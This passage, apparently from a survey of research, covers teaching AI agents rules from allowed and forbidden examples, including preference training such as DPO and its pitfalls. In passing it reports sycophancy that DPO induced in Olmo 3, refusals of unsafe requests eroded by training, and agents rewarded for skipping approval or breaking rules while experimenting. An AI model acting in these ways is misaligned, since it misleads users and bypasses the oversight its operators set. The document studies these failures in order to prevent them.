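In these games, a reliable answer is always available, but outside them a person has to supply it and may not have thought about the case before. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes GATE, an early system in which GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their decisions in new cases. The decisions were about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 either invented edge cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions about general preferences, or asked open-ended questions.

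Li and colleagues divided 388 participants among these methods and several alternatives, such as having people write down their preferences. GATE's methods led to better predictions than written preferences in six of ten comparisons, and people found them no more mentally demanding. For email addresses, only questions about edge cases gave a statistically significant improvement over asking nothing. For articles, open-ended questions did particularly well, so asking about a concrete case isn't always best.

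Asking about edge cases can also correct rules that people state wrongly. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An agent that followed the written rule would have rejected the ".edu" address.

*Co-DETECT* (2025) presents a system for experts who write rules for labeling texts, such as what counts as hate speech. GPT-4.1 labels 500 to 1,000 texts, rates its confidence and explains what makes the doubtful ones difficult. The system sorts these explanations into groups of 10 to 20, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each group into a general description with a suggested rule. The expert can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, and GPT-4.1 then relabels the texts. Angluin suggested in 1988 that questions about a description might be more practical than questions about fully detailed cases.

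Ten people tried Co-DETECT, including five co-authors of the paper who didn't know the workflow beforehand. Nine thought it could help them discover new edge cases, but four worried that it might miss some. Three of the ten checked 41 texts and found that the descriptions fitted 33 well.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 label three existing datasets with the original and the improved rules. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant texts a system finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The increase for positive emotions is large mainly because the original rules had led GPT-4.1 to miss almost all of them.

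A robot can ask for a demonstration instead of a label. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, the learner generates several constraints that are plausible given the demonstrations so far. It finds the point on a plausible boundary where it is most uncertain, then requests a demonstration whose start and goal lie on opposite sides of that point. The most efficient permitted route should pass along the boundary there and reveal its shape.

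With three simulated obstacles for a wheeled vehicle, this method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of sampled positions as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random starts and goals. It made far fewer errors near the boundaries. For a simulated drone, its accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 94.2% for random starts and goals. An optimization program computed the demonstrations, so the results don't show how well people would provide them. The method never requires anyone to break the constraint, which the paper describes as important for robots that could cause harm.

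### Asking instead of trying

If the agent that searched for the recipient limit had sent the messages instead of asking about them, it would have broken the rule three times, with messages to 57, 53 and 51 people. An efficient question has roughly equal chances of "yes" and "no", so an agent that experiments efficiently will break the rule in about half of its experiments. It takes the manager a moment to answer a question about sending the payroll to the newspaper, but nobody can take the payroll back once the agent has sent it.

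Acting on a borderline case instead of asking about it also gives less reliable labels. If an agent sends a message and nobody objects, the manager may have approved of it or may not have seen it. An agent that treats silence as permission could record a forbidden message as a positive example, and candidate elimination would then permanently discard the true rule.

An agent that never asks about borderline cases can test its guess about what is allowed only by acting on it. Because it does only what it believes is allowed, it never finds out if the guess is too narrow. It finds out that the guess is too broad only if it does something forbidden and someone notices.

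Answering questions takes people's time, however. Li and colleagues describe the aim as balancing the time and effort people spend against how well the system's choices match theirs. Their experiment fixed the time at five minutes, so it didn't test when a question is worth the interruption.

Whether an agent should ask before sending a message depends on how likely the message is to be forbidden and how much staff time each option would take. As a rough example, suppose a forbidden message takes staff 1,000 minutes to put right, holding back a permitted one wastes 10 minutes, and a question takes 3. If *p* is the chance that the message is forbidden, the expected loss is 1,000*p* minutes for sending it and 10(1 − *p*) minutes for holding it back. Asking takes the least time on average when *p* is between 0.3% and 70%. The agent should send the message if *p* is below that range and hold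 it back if *p* is above it. If the harm is irreversible and very large, the lower limit falls close to zero.

An answer is more useful if it also applies to later messages. If it settles the same question for 20 messages, asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.015% and 98.5%. So an agent should ask more at the start of a job and prefer questions whose answers it can reuse.

Asking about a whole group of cases, as Co-DETECT does, also reduces interruptions. But a manager who approves a general description may approve cases they would have rejected individually. The agent can reduce that risk by showing the description with the most doubtful message it covers.

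## Training on wanted and unwanted examples together

An agent that asks before it acts gradually collects messages that its manager allowed and messages that its manager refused. Candidate elimination would use them to delete rules, but a neural network has no list of rules to delete. It assigns probabilities to actions or words, and training changes those probabilities. Methods that train on both kinds of example therefore raise a score for wanted behavior and lower it for unwanted behavior. A common choice is

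score = log P(behavior | wanted examples) − α log P(behavior | unwanted examples).

The first term measures how typical a behavior is of the wanted examples, the second measures how typical it is of the unwanted ones, and α sets how much the unwanted examples count. If α is 1 and a step is equally common in both sets, the terms cancel for that step. So when a forbidden recording matches the allowed ones in every step but one, only that step affects the score. A forbidden recording that differs from the allowed ones in many steps also counts against harmless steps that happen to be missing from the allowed recordings.

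### Imitating good recordings and avoiding bad ones

Hoang and colleagues use this idea for agents that learn from recordings, without trying anything out. Their method, ContraDICE, describes behavior by how often an agent reaches each state and takes each action there. If *d* stands for these frequencies, and *d*ᴳ and *d*ᴮ for those in the good and bad recordings, training minimizes

KL(*d* ‖ *d*ᴳ) − α KL(*d* ‖ *d*ᴮ).

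The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(*d* ‖ *d*ᴳ) is the average of log(*d*/*d*ᴳ) over everything the agent does. It is zero when the agent behaves exactly as in the good recordings, and grows when the agent often does things that are rare in them. Subtracting the other divergence rewards the agent for being unlike the bad recordings. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex in *d* if α is at most 1, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

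For a single decision, the best frequencies have a simple formula. With α = 0.5, they are proportional to (*d*ᴳ)²/*d*ᴮ. Suppose an office agent has three options:

| Action | Good recordings | Bad recordings | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get approval, then send | 60% | 10% | 92% |
| Hold the message | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| Send without approval | 10% | 60% | 0.4% |

Imitating the good recordings alone would reproduce their 10% of unapproved messages. Training on the bad recordings as well nearly eliminates those messages. It doesn't penalize holding the message, because holding is equally common in both sets. The share of held messages falls only because the share of approved messages rises.

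The researchers tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks, such as walking and opening a door with a robot hand. Each dataset had one expert recording, 10 or 25 bad ones, and a large unlabeled collection that included some expert recordings. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert's.

| Method | Labeled recordings it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Expert and bad | 94.1 |
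| ContraDICE without bad recordings | Expert | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB | Expert and bad | 9.2 |

SafeDICE, an earlier method for avoiding undesirable behavior, cannot use a separate set of expert recordings, so its low score doesn't show how much better ContraDICE handles bad recordings. A fairer comparison is between the two versions of ContraDICE. Adding bad recordings raised the score on all 18 datasets, although some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. DWBC-GB, the researchers' own adaptation of another method, had the same data and mostly failed, so the way a method uses bad recordings matters a great deal.

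ContraDICE performed well with only one bad recording, and ten were enough for its best results on the walking and hand tasks. Without any bad recordings, it needed three to five expert recordings to do as well as it could. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad recordings are about as useful as one expert recording on these tasks.

The bad recordings, however, showed poor performance rather than forbidden behavior. Many came from agents that moved at random or had only partly learned the task. Most of the unlabeled collection came from the same source as the bad recordings, so labeling ten of them probably helped the program recognize which of the others to discount. The experiments don't test whether ten recordings of skilled agents breaking a rule would be enough to teach that rule.

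### Separate models for right and wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret train one copy of a language model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then score each answer by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second. Suppose the right answer is "table salt", but the first copy gives it a probability of 25% and gives "salt water" 30%. The first copy alone would answer wrongly. If the second copy gives "table salt" 10% and "salt water" 40%, the scores are log(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 and log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, so "table salt" has the higher score.

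The training set contained 6,615 school science questions. One copy of the model learned from the right answers, and the other learned from a randomly chosen wrong option for each question. The test used 1,172 different questions.

| Model | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64% | 64% | 81% |
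| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52% | 55% | 73% |

The table shows results with plausible wrong answers. With Mistral-7B, irrelevant answers from other science questions helped less than plausible wrong answers, but more than the unrelated text described earlier.

Most of the improvement came early, with nearly 15 percentage points added between 64 and 128 wrong answers. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the copy trained on right answers with the untrained model gave about the same accuracy, so the right answers were hardly necessary. Accuracy was highest when the wrong-answer copy had a weight of 0.9 to 1.0.

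The likelihoods help explain this. Training on right answers made them more likely but barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, even though this copy's training included no right answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge to tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. Training on a hundred or so wrong answers can teach a model to use facts it already has, but it can't supply the facts for a thousand other questions.

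This limits what the experiment shows about learning a boundary. A model's earlier training may have included the fact that salt water is a mixture, but it couldn't have included a company's private rule about attachments, so further training would have no such knowledge to bring out. The method only ranks answers it is given, and Hamdan and Yuret note that it can't easily generate new ones. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions, with models of three to seven billion parameters.

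Their other test, HellaSwag, asks a model to choose the right ending for a short text. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 85% after training on right endings alone and 96% after training on both right and wrong endings. A language model wrote the wrong endings, so the model trained on both may partly have learned to recognize machine-written text. Training on pairs of responses has a similar problem.

### Direct preference optimization

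Developers usually want one model that can write its own responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains such a model on pairs. Each pair contains a request, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. Training minimizes the loss

−log σ( β [ log(P(*y*⁺)/P₀(*y*⁺)) − log(P(*y*⁻)/P₀(*y*⁻)) ] ).

P is the probability the model currently assigns to a response, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability *relative to* the rejected one.

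The DPO loss depends on how much the preferred response gains in probability relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.63 if the preferred response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

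The formula also shows why similar responses might make good pairs. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if both responses begin with the same ten words, the terms for those words cancel and training depends only on what follows. If the responses differ from the first word, no terms cancel this way, and any difference between them, including tone and layout, can help the model lower its loss.

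### The case for minimal differences

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue for keeping wanted and unwanted examples this close. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, answers a request, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revises the answer with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

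They compared these pairs with two alternatives based on the same 32,000 requests. In one, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising. In the other, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. They trained with DPO and with their own variant, APO-zero, which has separate terms for raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The table gives the largest change in score, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a difficult general test. The overlap is the share of all tokens in a pair that appear in both responses.

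| Preferred response | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's new answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| The better of Llama's two answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that minimal differences help, because the same strong model wrote the preferred responses in both. Its revisions improved results, while its new answers made them worse. However, revisions did better than Llama's own pairs only with APO-zero. On a later version of the test, revisions and Llama's pairs gave similar gains under both methods, between 5 and 6 points.

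The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests. One of Llama's answers said that two of five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three, but it also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". It had been told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so the two answers in a pair could differ in all three, and Winston's program could not have determined from such a pair which difference mattered.

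Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure how much of the difference between two responses is useful. Their score for a pair is

DCRM = (σ(*r*) − 0.5) / (*e* + *p* + 1).

Here *r* is how much better the preferred response is according to a reward model, a separate program that rates responses. The edit distance *e* is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and *p* is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. A high score means that the preferred response is rated much better although the two differ little in wording and probability.

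Across the models Huang and Goyal trained, the average DCRM of the training pairs had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. They then used DCRM to choose pairs from a pool of existing responses. Training Llama-3.2-1B on pairs from two other models had given it a win rate of 20.0% against GPT-4. Choosing pairs with a high DCRM from the same two models raised it to 24.5%.

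They also removed parts of the formula to see which mattered. With Llama-2-7B, the full formula gave a win rate of 22.4%. Without the reward difference, the program chose the most similar pairs. The win rate was then 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% before training, so similar wording helps little if the preferred response isn't clearly better.

### The case for large quality gaps

Other developers recommend making the rejected response much worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, calls high contrast between responses "critical" for DPO. The models that supplied the responses had all become so good that their answers no longer differed enough, so the developers lowered the quality of the rejected ones. The new pairs worked significantly better than those for the previous generation, Olmo 2.

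Olmo 3 also uses a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that needs no judge to compare responses. One model writes every preferred response, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Even weak models can supply useful pairs this way. The best dataset made with weak models used one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. Inspection found mathematics and coding pairs in which only the larger model was right, and factual pairs in which it gave more detail.

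In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how the gap affects reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics solutions, with the rejected ones always written by a 3-billion-parameter model and the preferred ones by increasingly capable models. Results in mathematics barely changed as the gap grew, but results in science and programming, which the training hadn't covered, improved steadily. A judging model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether each step followed from the last. The average difference between preferred and rejected solutions on that quality grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

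Choosing individual pairs with large gaps in quality also reduced the amount of data needed. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps scored within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500.

When a model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions, the difference that matters may have little to do with the final answer. Lee and colleagues took solutions from a single model and trained on pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning. That fits the reversed pairs less well, because a wrong solution isn't usually better reasoned than a right one. Some of the improvement may come from an effect that all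 the combinations share, regardless of which solution is labelled as preferred.

### What else separates a strong model from a weak one

If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two becomes part of the lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a habit reveals. If the stronger model shows it in a share *p*₁ of its responses and the weaker one in a share *p*₂, someone who looks only at this habit can identify the preferred response with accuracy

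½ + ½|*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

For instance, if the stronger model uses bold headings in 90% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, choosing by headings alone picks the preferred response 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

The effect was large in real pairs. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the formatting of answers to mathematics problems, ignoring length. It ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, chosen as an extreme case.

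They then trained OLMo2-1B on pairs of responses from many models, ranked by a judge, and separately on pairs from two models at a time. The judged pairs raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Pairs drawn from nine models without a judge helped three of four other models a little, but the judged pairs worked much better. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they haven't shown directly that these caused the poor results. They trained models of at most eight billion parameters.

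Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a more worrying side effect of DPO in Olmo 3 itself. They asked the seven-billion-parameter model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

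Most of the increase came from the two-model pairs. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the weaker model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training only on the preferred responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

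No individual pair seemed to teach the model to give in to pressure. A search of the full dataset of about 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of the preferred responses in those pairs abandoned a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. A person checking the pairs one at a time would have seen only good responses next to bad ones.

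### Close in wording or close in quality

Some of the disagreement over "contrast" comes from using the word in two ways. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call a pair contrastive if it has few irrelevant differences, whereas *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is about a large difference in quality. *Olmo 3* cites both as evidence that high contrast helps. But a pair can be close in wording and far apart in quality, so the two recommendations are compatible:

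| | Small difference in quality | Large difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Two versions of a good answer with a few synonyms changed | A correct calculation and a copy with one wrong step |
| Different wording | Two good answers by different writers | A strong model's answer and a weak model's answer |

A near miss belongs in the top right. An approved message and an unapproved one can have almost identical wording, and DCRM favors such pairs. Huang and Goyal got poor results when they left out the reward difference, which meant choosing pairs for similar wording and ignoring quality. The results of Curci and Blank show the risk of a large gap in quality between responses that also differ in many other ways.

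To teach the approval rule, a company could have a single model write both responses to each request, identical until one asks for approval and the other sends the document. The writer's habits then wouldn't indicate which response was wanted. These studies don't show how well such pairs would work for agents, because they mostly measured general helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning.

### When the wanted response becomes less likely too

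When the preferred and rejected responses are similar, DPO can make the preferred response less likely while still widening its lead over the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect, called *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmless variants or the opposite of what the developer wanted.

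In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They trained it on a single statement to prefer "No" over "Never". With OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The reason lies in how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and has another list for each token it could produce. The better the two lists match, the higher the token's score. Training on this pair moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, as a simplification, that each word has just one number, for how strongly it expresses refusal:

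| Word | Number | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | +1 |
| No | 1 | −1 |
| Never | 2 | −2 |

Subtracting the number for "Never" from the number for "No" gives the direction, 1 − 2 = −1, and each word's score changes by its number times −1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but both fall and "Yes" rises. What "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out, leaving a direction that points away from refusal. In candidate elimination, a near miss can only remove rules that contradict its label, whereas a gradient update pushes the model in a direction that can favor other responses over the preferred one.

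For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If **s**⁺ and **s**⁻ are the sums of the hidden states the model goes through for the preferred and rejected responses, then

CHES = **s**⁺ · **s**⁻ − ‖**s**⁺‖².

A higher score means the model treats the two responses in a pair as more alike. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. In groups with low scores, that probability rose. Edit distance didn't predict the effect. The score measures a third kind of closeness, separate from wording and quality, which people can't judge by reading the pair.

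Displacement is often harmless, since DPO generally improves models. But it did serious damage when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of the requests, both were refusals. The training therefore often made one refusal less likely in order to favor another.

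Most of these pairs contained no negative example in the concept-learning sense. If the concept is "refuses the unsafe request", both responses belong to it, and "rejected" means only that one is a worse refusal. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary, tended to have lower CHES scores. But even these pairs aren't guaranteed to be safe, because an approved and an unapproved message could also have nearly the same hidden states, especially if the model has never been trained to distinguish them.

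Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response also prevented the drop, though filtering raised the refusal rate further. Displacement may be one reason why training on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' closely matched revisions helped so much more with APO-zero than with DPO on their main test. Developers can miss the problem if they track only the gap between the two responses, because it widens whether or not the preferred response becomes more likely, so they also need to track the preferred response's probability.

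## Which feature makes an example forbidden

When a company labels a message "forbidden", the label alone doesn't show which feature of the message made it forbidden. This uncertainty about negative examples is called *attribution ambiguity*. Winston avoided the problem by having a teacher construct near misses, but an agent's logs mostly contain failures that nobody designed, and one failure can have many faults.

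Suppose the office agent has seen its first allowed message and then learns that it must not send a public document to an outsider without approval. Six of the eight lists of requirements still fit. Under two of them, only the recipient was wrong. Under another two, only the missing approval was wrong. The last two require both a colleague and approval. One more message can settle the matter, if the company allows it:

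| Next message | If allowed | If forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public document to an outsider, approved | The missing approval was the reason (2 rules left) | The recipient was a reason, and the missing approval may be another (4 rules left) |
| Public document to a colleague, not approved | The recipient was the reason (2 rules left) | The missing approval was a reason, and the recipient may be another (4 rules left) |

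If the company requires both a colleague and approval, no single message can show this, and the agent needs both messages in the table.

### Four questions about one label

The agent in this example has only three features and a single action to consider. Suppose instead that it spends forty steps tidying a shared drive, deletes a draft contract along the way and later empties the trash. Someone labels the whole run "avoid this". Four questions remain:

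| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which feature was wrong? | The file was a contract, it belonged to another team, or nobody had approved the deletion |
| Which moment was wrong? | Selecting the file, deleting it, or emptying the trash |
| How general is the ban? | This file, this folder, or any deletion |
| Was the act wrong, or its outcome? | Deleting the file was wrong in itself, or only because somebody still needed it |

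Choosing one answer to each question gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 explanations, even without combinations of faults.

To find out how general the ban is, the agent needs examples involving other files, both in the same folder as the deleted file and in other folders. If the company allows it to delete another file in the same folder, the ban can't cover the whole folder. If the company forbids that deletion but allows one in another folder, the ban covers more than the one file but not all deletions.

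To teach that an act is forbidden whatever its outcome, a supervisor has to label it as forbidden even when it does no harm. Training based on final results usually lacks such labels. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines models that call software tools and often retry after an error. If the final answer is wrong, training penalizes the failed call and every later retry, including retries that worked. Training on final results can also reward a violation, as when an agent skips approval for a document that happens to be harmless.

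The true reason may also be missing from the learner's features, like the width of the arch in Winston's program. If a lawyer had emailed everyone an order to preserve the contract, and the agent couldn't read the email, all 54 explanations would be wrong. Further examples can reveal that a feature is missing, but not which one, if the company allows one deletion and forbids another that looks identical to the agent. If all the protected files are in one folder, the agent may conclude that the folder is the reason and make no mistakes until the lawyer protects a file somewhere else.

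### Finding the moment

If an agent's only reward comes at the end of a run, every action in a failed run gets the same credit, as every token did in the wrong mathematics answers. *PGPO* (2026) adds that giving earlier actions a smaller share of the final reward doesn't help if failure earns zero, because every action still gets zero.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) estimates how much of this credit is misplaced in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps. About 8% to 38% of the segments in failed responses had increased the expected reward, so a uniform penalty would discourage useful segments. In successful responses, about 1% to 5% of segments had reduced the expected reward.

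If a failed run and a successful one begin the same way, training can penalize only what the failed run does after the two separate. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) does this for a model that sometimes gives a wrong answer too early but succeeds if it keeps looking. The model still reads the shared beginning during training, but the penalty applies only to the wrong answer.

*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) uses the separation point differently, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It compares each failed run, step by step, with the shortest successful run of the same task. The earlier the two separate, the more strongly training suppresses the failed run. For example, a 12-step run that goes wrong at step 3 has ten erroneous steps, while one that goes wrong at step 11 has only two and is penalized less. This makes sense if the aim is to finish the task,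 but it suits prohibitions poorly, because an agent that prepares a message perfectly and skips approval at the last step would get one of the mildest penalties.

The first difference may also be harmless. A failed run might open two folders in an unusual order long before it deletes the wrong file. *My FAULT* (2026), which tests a way of assigning blame to individual steps, uses a separate language model to pick the earliest decisive step, the one whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* likewise tells its model to prefer early causes, but adds "do not force an early cause" for cases where the evidence appears only later. Overall resemblance to a good run is also a poor guide. *CARF* (2026) warns that segments of nearly successful robot runs can closely resemble good demonstrations and still contain the critical failure.

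In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) criticizes methods that push an agent away from every step of a failed run, and proposes penalties only where failed runs diverge from successful ones. Islam tests a softer version of this idea, called CCHAL, which still learns behavior from successful runs but gives more weight to decisions that differ between successful and failed runs.

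For each situation in a successful run, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar situations in other successful runs and the 15 most similar in failed ones. It then compares the actions people took in the two groups, with a score that is 0 when the groups act alike and 1 when they never choose the same action. Suppose office staff asked for approval in 14 of the 15 successful cases and 2 of the 15 failed ones. After the method's adjustment for small samples, the score is about 0.4. If both groups had asked equally often, the score would be 0, and the method would give the decision little weight.

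Islam tested CCHAL on three sets of hospital records about preventing septic shock and on records of students choosing how to work through probability problems. CCHAL compared patients with similar initial risk, so that sicker patients wouldn't make a treatment look like a mistake. The table gives the Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual decisions, up to a maximum of 1.

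| Records | CCHAL | CCHAL with uniform weights | Earlier method, THEMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.794 | 0.545 | 0.744 |
| Christiana Care | 0.605 | 0.468 | 0.517 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.890 | 0.769 | 0.883 |
| Tutoring | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.617 |

Uniform weights, which ignore the differences between successful and failed runs, reduced the score by 31.4% on the Mayo records, 22.6% at Christiana Care, 13.6% on MIMIC-III and not at all in tutoring. Islam links the size of the loss to the length of the runs, which averaged 65 steps at Mayo and 34 at Christiana Care, compared with ten decisions per student in tutoring. Finding the important moment should matter more in longer runs because there are more moments to choose from.

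THEMES also weights every decision within a run equally, yet it scored much closer to CCHAL on all the hospital records. Removing either of CCHAL's other two main components lowered its score about as much as removing the divergence weights, so the large drops may partly reflect how tightly its parts depend on each other. The experiment measured how well the method predicted people's decisions, but didn't test whether an agent trained this way would avoid forbidden ones.

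### When a rejected answer got something right

Preference training has the same difficulty with features. Suppose an instruction tells a model to keep a message under 200 words, include a reference number and leave out the client's name. One answer meets the first two requirements but names the client. The other leaves out the name, but it runs over 200 words and lacks the number. A developer who counts the requirements each answer meets will prefer the first. DPO then raises the probability of the answer that names the client relative to the one that doesn't.

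Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, found that such conflicts are common. When they built pairs directly from a model's own answers, the preferred answer was at least as good as the other on every requirement in only 63% of pairs. Their remedy, reverse preference optimization (RPO), changes the instruction instead of the answers by reversing each requirement that the preferred answer broke. In the example, the instruction would now require the message to name the client. The short answer then meets all three requirements and the long one meets none.

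With Llama-3.1-8B, RPO scored 4.6 points higher than DPO on one test of following instructions over several turns and 2.5 points higher on another. RPO also scored higher on the first test when both methods had the same number of training pairs.

Near misses didn't do best in this setting. Huang and colleagues trained models on 5,000 pairs that differed in one requirement, 5,000 that differed in two and 5,000 that differed in at least three. On the first test, the models met 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of the requirements. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model that judged the answers made mistakes. When a pair differs in only one requirement, one wrong judgment can teach the model the opposite of what was intended, whereas a pair with several differences still has some correct judgments. The instruction also states every requirement, so the model doesn't have to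 work out the rule from the pair alone, which is the task where a near miss would help most.

A language model writes the reversals, and it sometimes gets the level of generality wrong. For instance, it reversed "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" to "Replies must end with a period". The answer that broke the original rule might have ended with a question mark, so the correct reversal is "Replies must *not* end with an exclamation mark". In a check of 500 reversals, 8.4% were unacceptable and another 2.4% involved requirements with no clear opposite.

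RPO is less suitable for prohibitions that should hold whatever the instruction says. Reversing "never send the payroll outside the company" produces an instruction to send it, and an answer that does so becomes the preferred example. This would teach the agent that the ban depends on the wording of its instructions. It is safer to discard the pair or write a preferred answer that obeys the rule.

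### Minimal edits and what they leave out

Another remedy is to edit the forbidden example until it becomes allowed, changing as little as possible. This works very well if the company's rule is a list of requirements. Suppose a forbidden message lacks five features. Any one or more of them could be the reason it is forbidden, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possibilities. If adding approval is enough to make the message allowed, the other four missing features can't be required, so this one example rules out every possibility except approval alone. Making an allowed message forbidden by removing its approval would also show that approval is required, but it would leave the other features in doubt.

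Some cases have more than one minimal repair. If the company allows any message that goes to a colleague *or* has approval, someone can repair an unapproved message to an outsider by getting approval or by sending it to a colleague instead. An agent that considers only rules that are lists of requirements, and sees only the approved version, will conclude that every message needs approval.

This problem often arises when people edit text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. They gave each review to two editors. Both editors changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This share was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

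Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built a program that searches for small edits that change a model's classification. On 76 film reviews, it changed only about 30% of the words that human editors had changed. This is weaker evidence that an example can be repaired in more than one way, because the program was trying to change the model's answer and the editors were trying to change the review's meaning. In one enthusiastic review, the program got a negative classification just by replacing "7/10" with "4/10". Such an edit can show that a model relies on the wrong feature.

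Ross and colleagues also show why the reason an object belongs in one place can depend on the alternative it is compared with. A clean pillowcase that isn't in use belongs in a drawer. It goes there rather than on the bed because nobody is using it, and rather than in the laundry hamper because it is clean. Both explanations are correct, but each includes only the feature that separates the drawer from one alternative.

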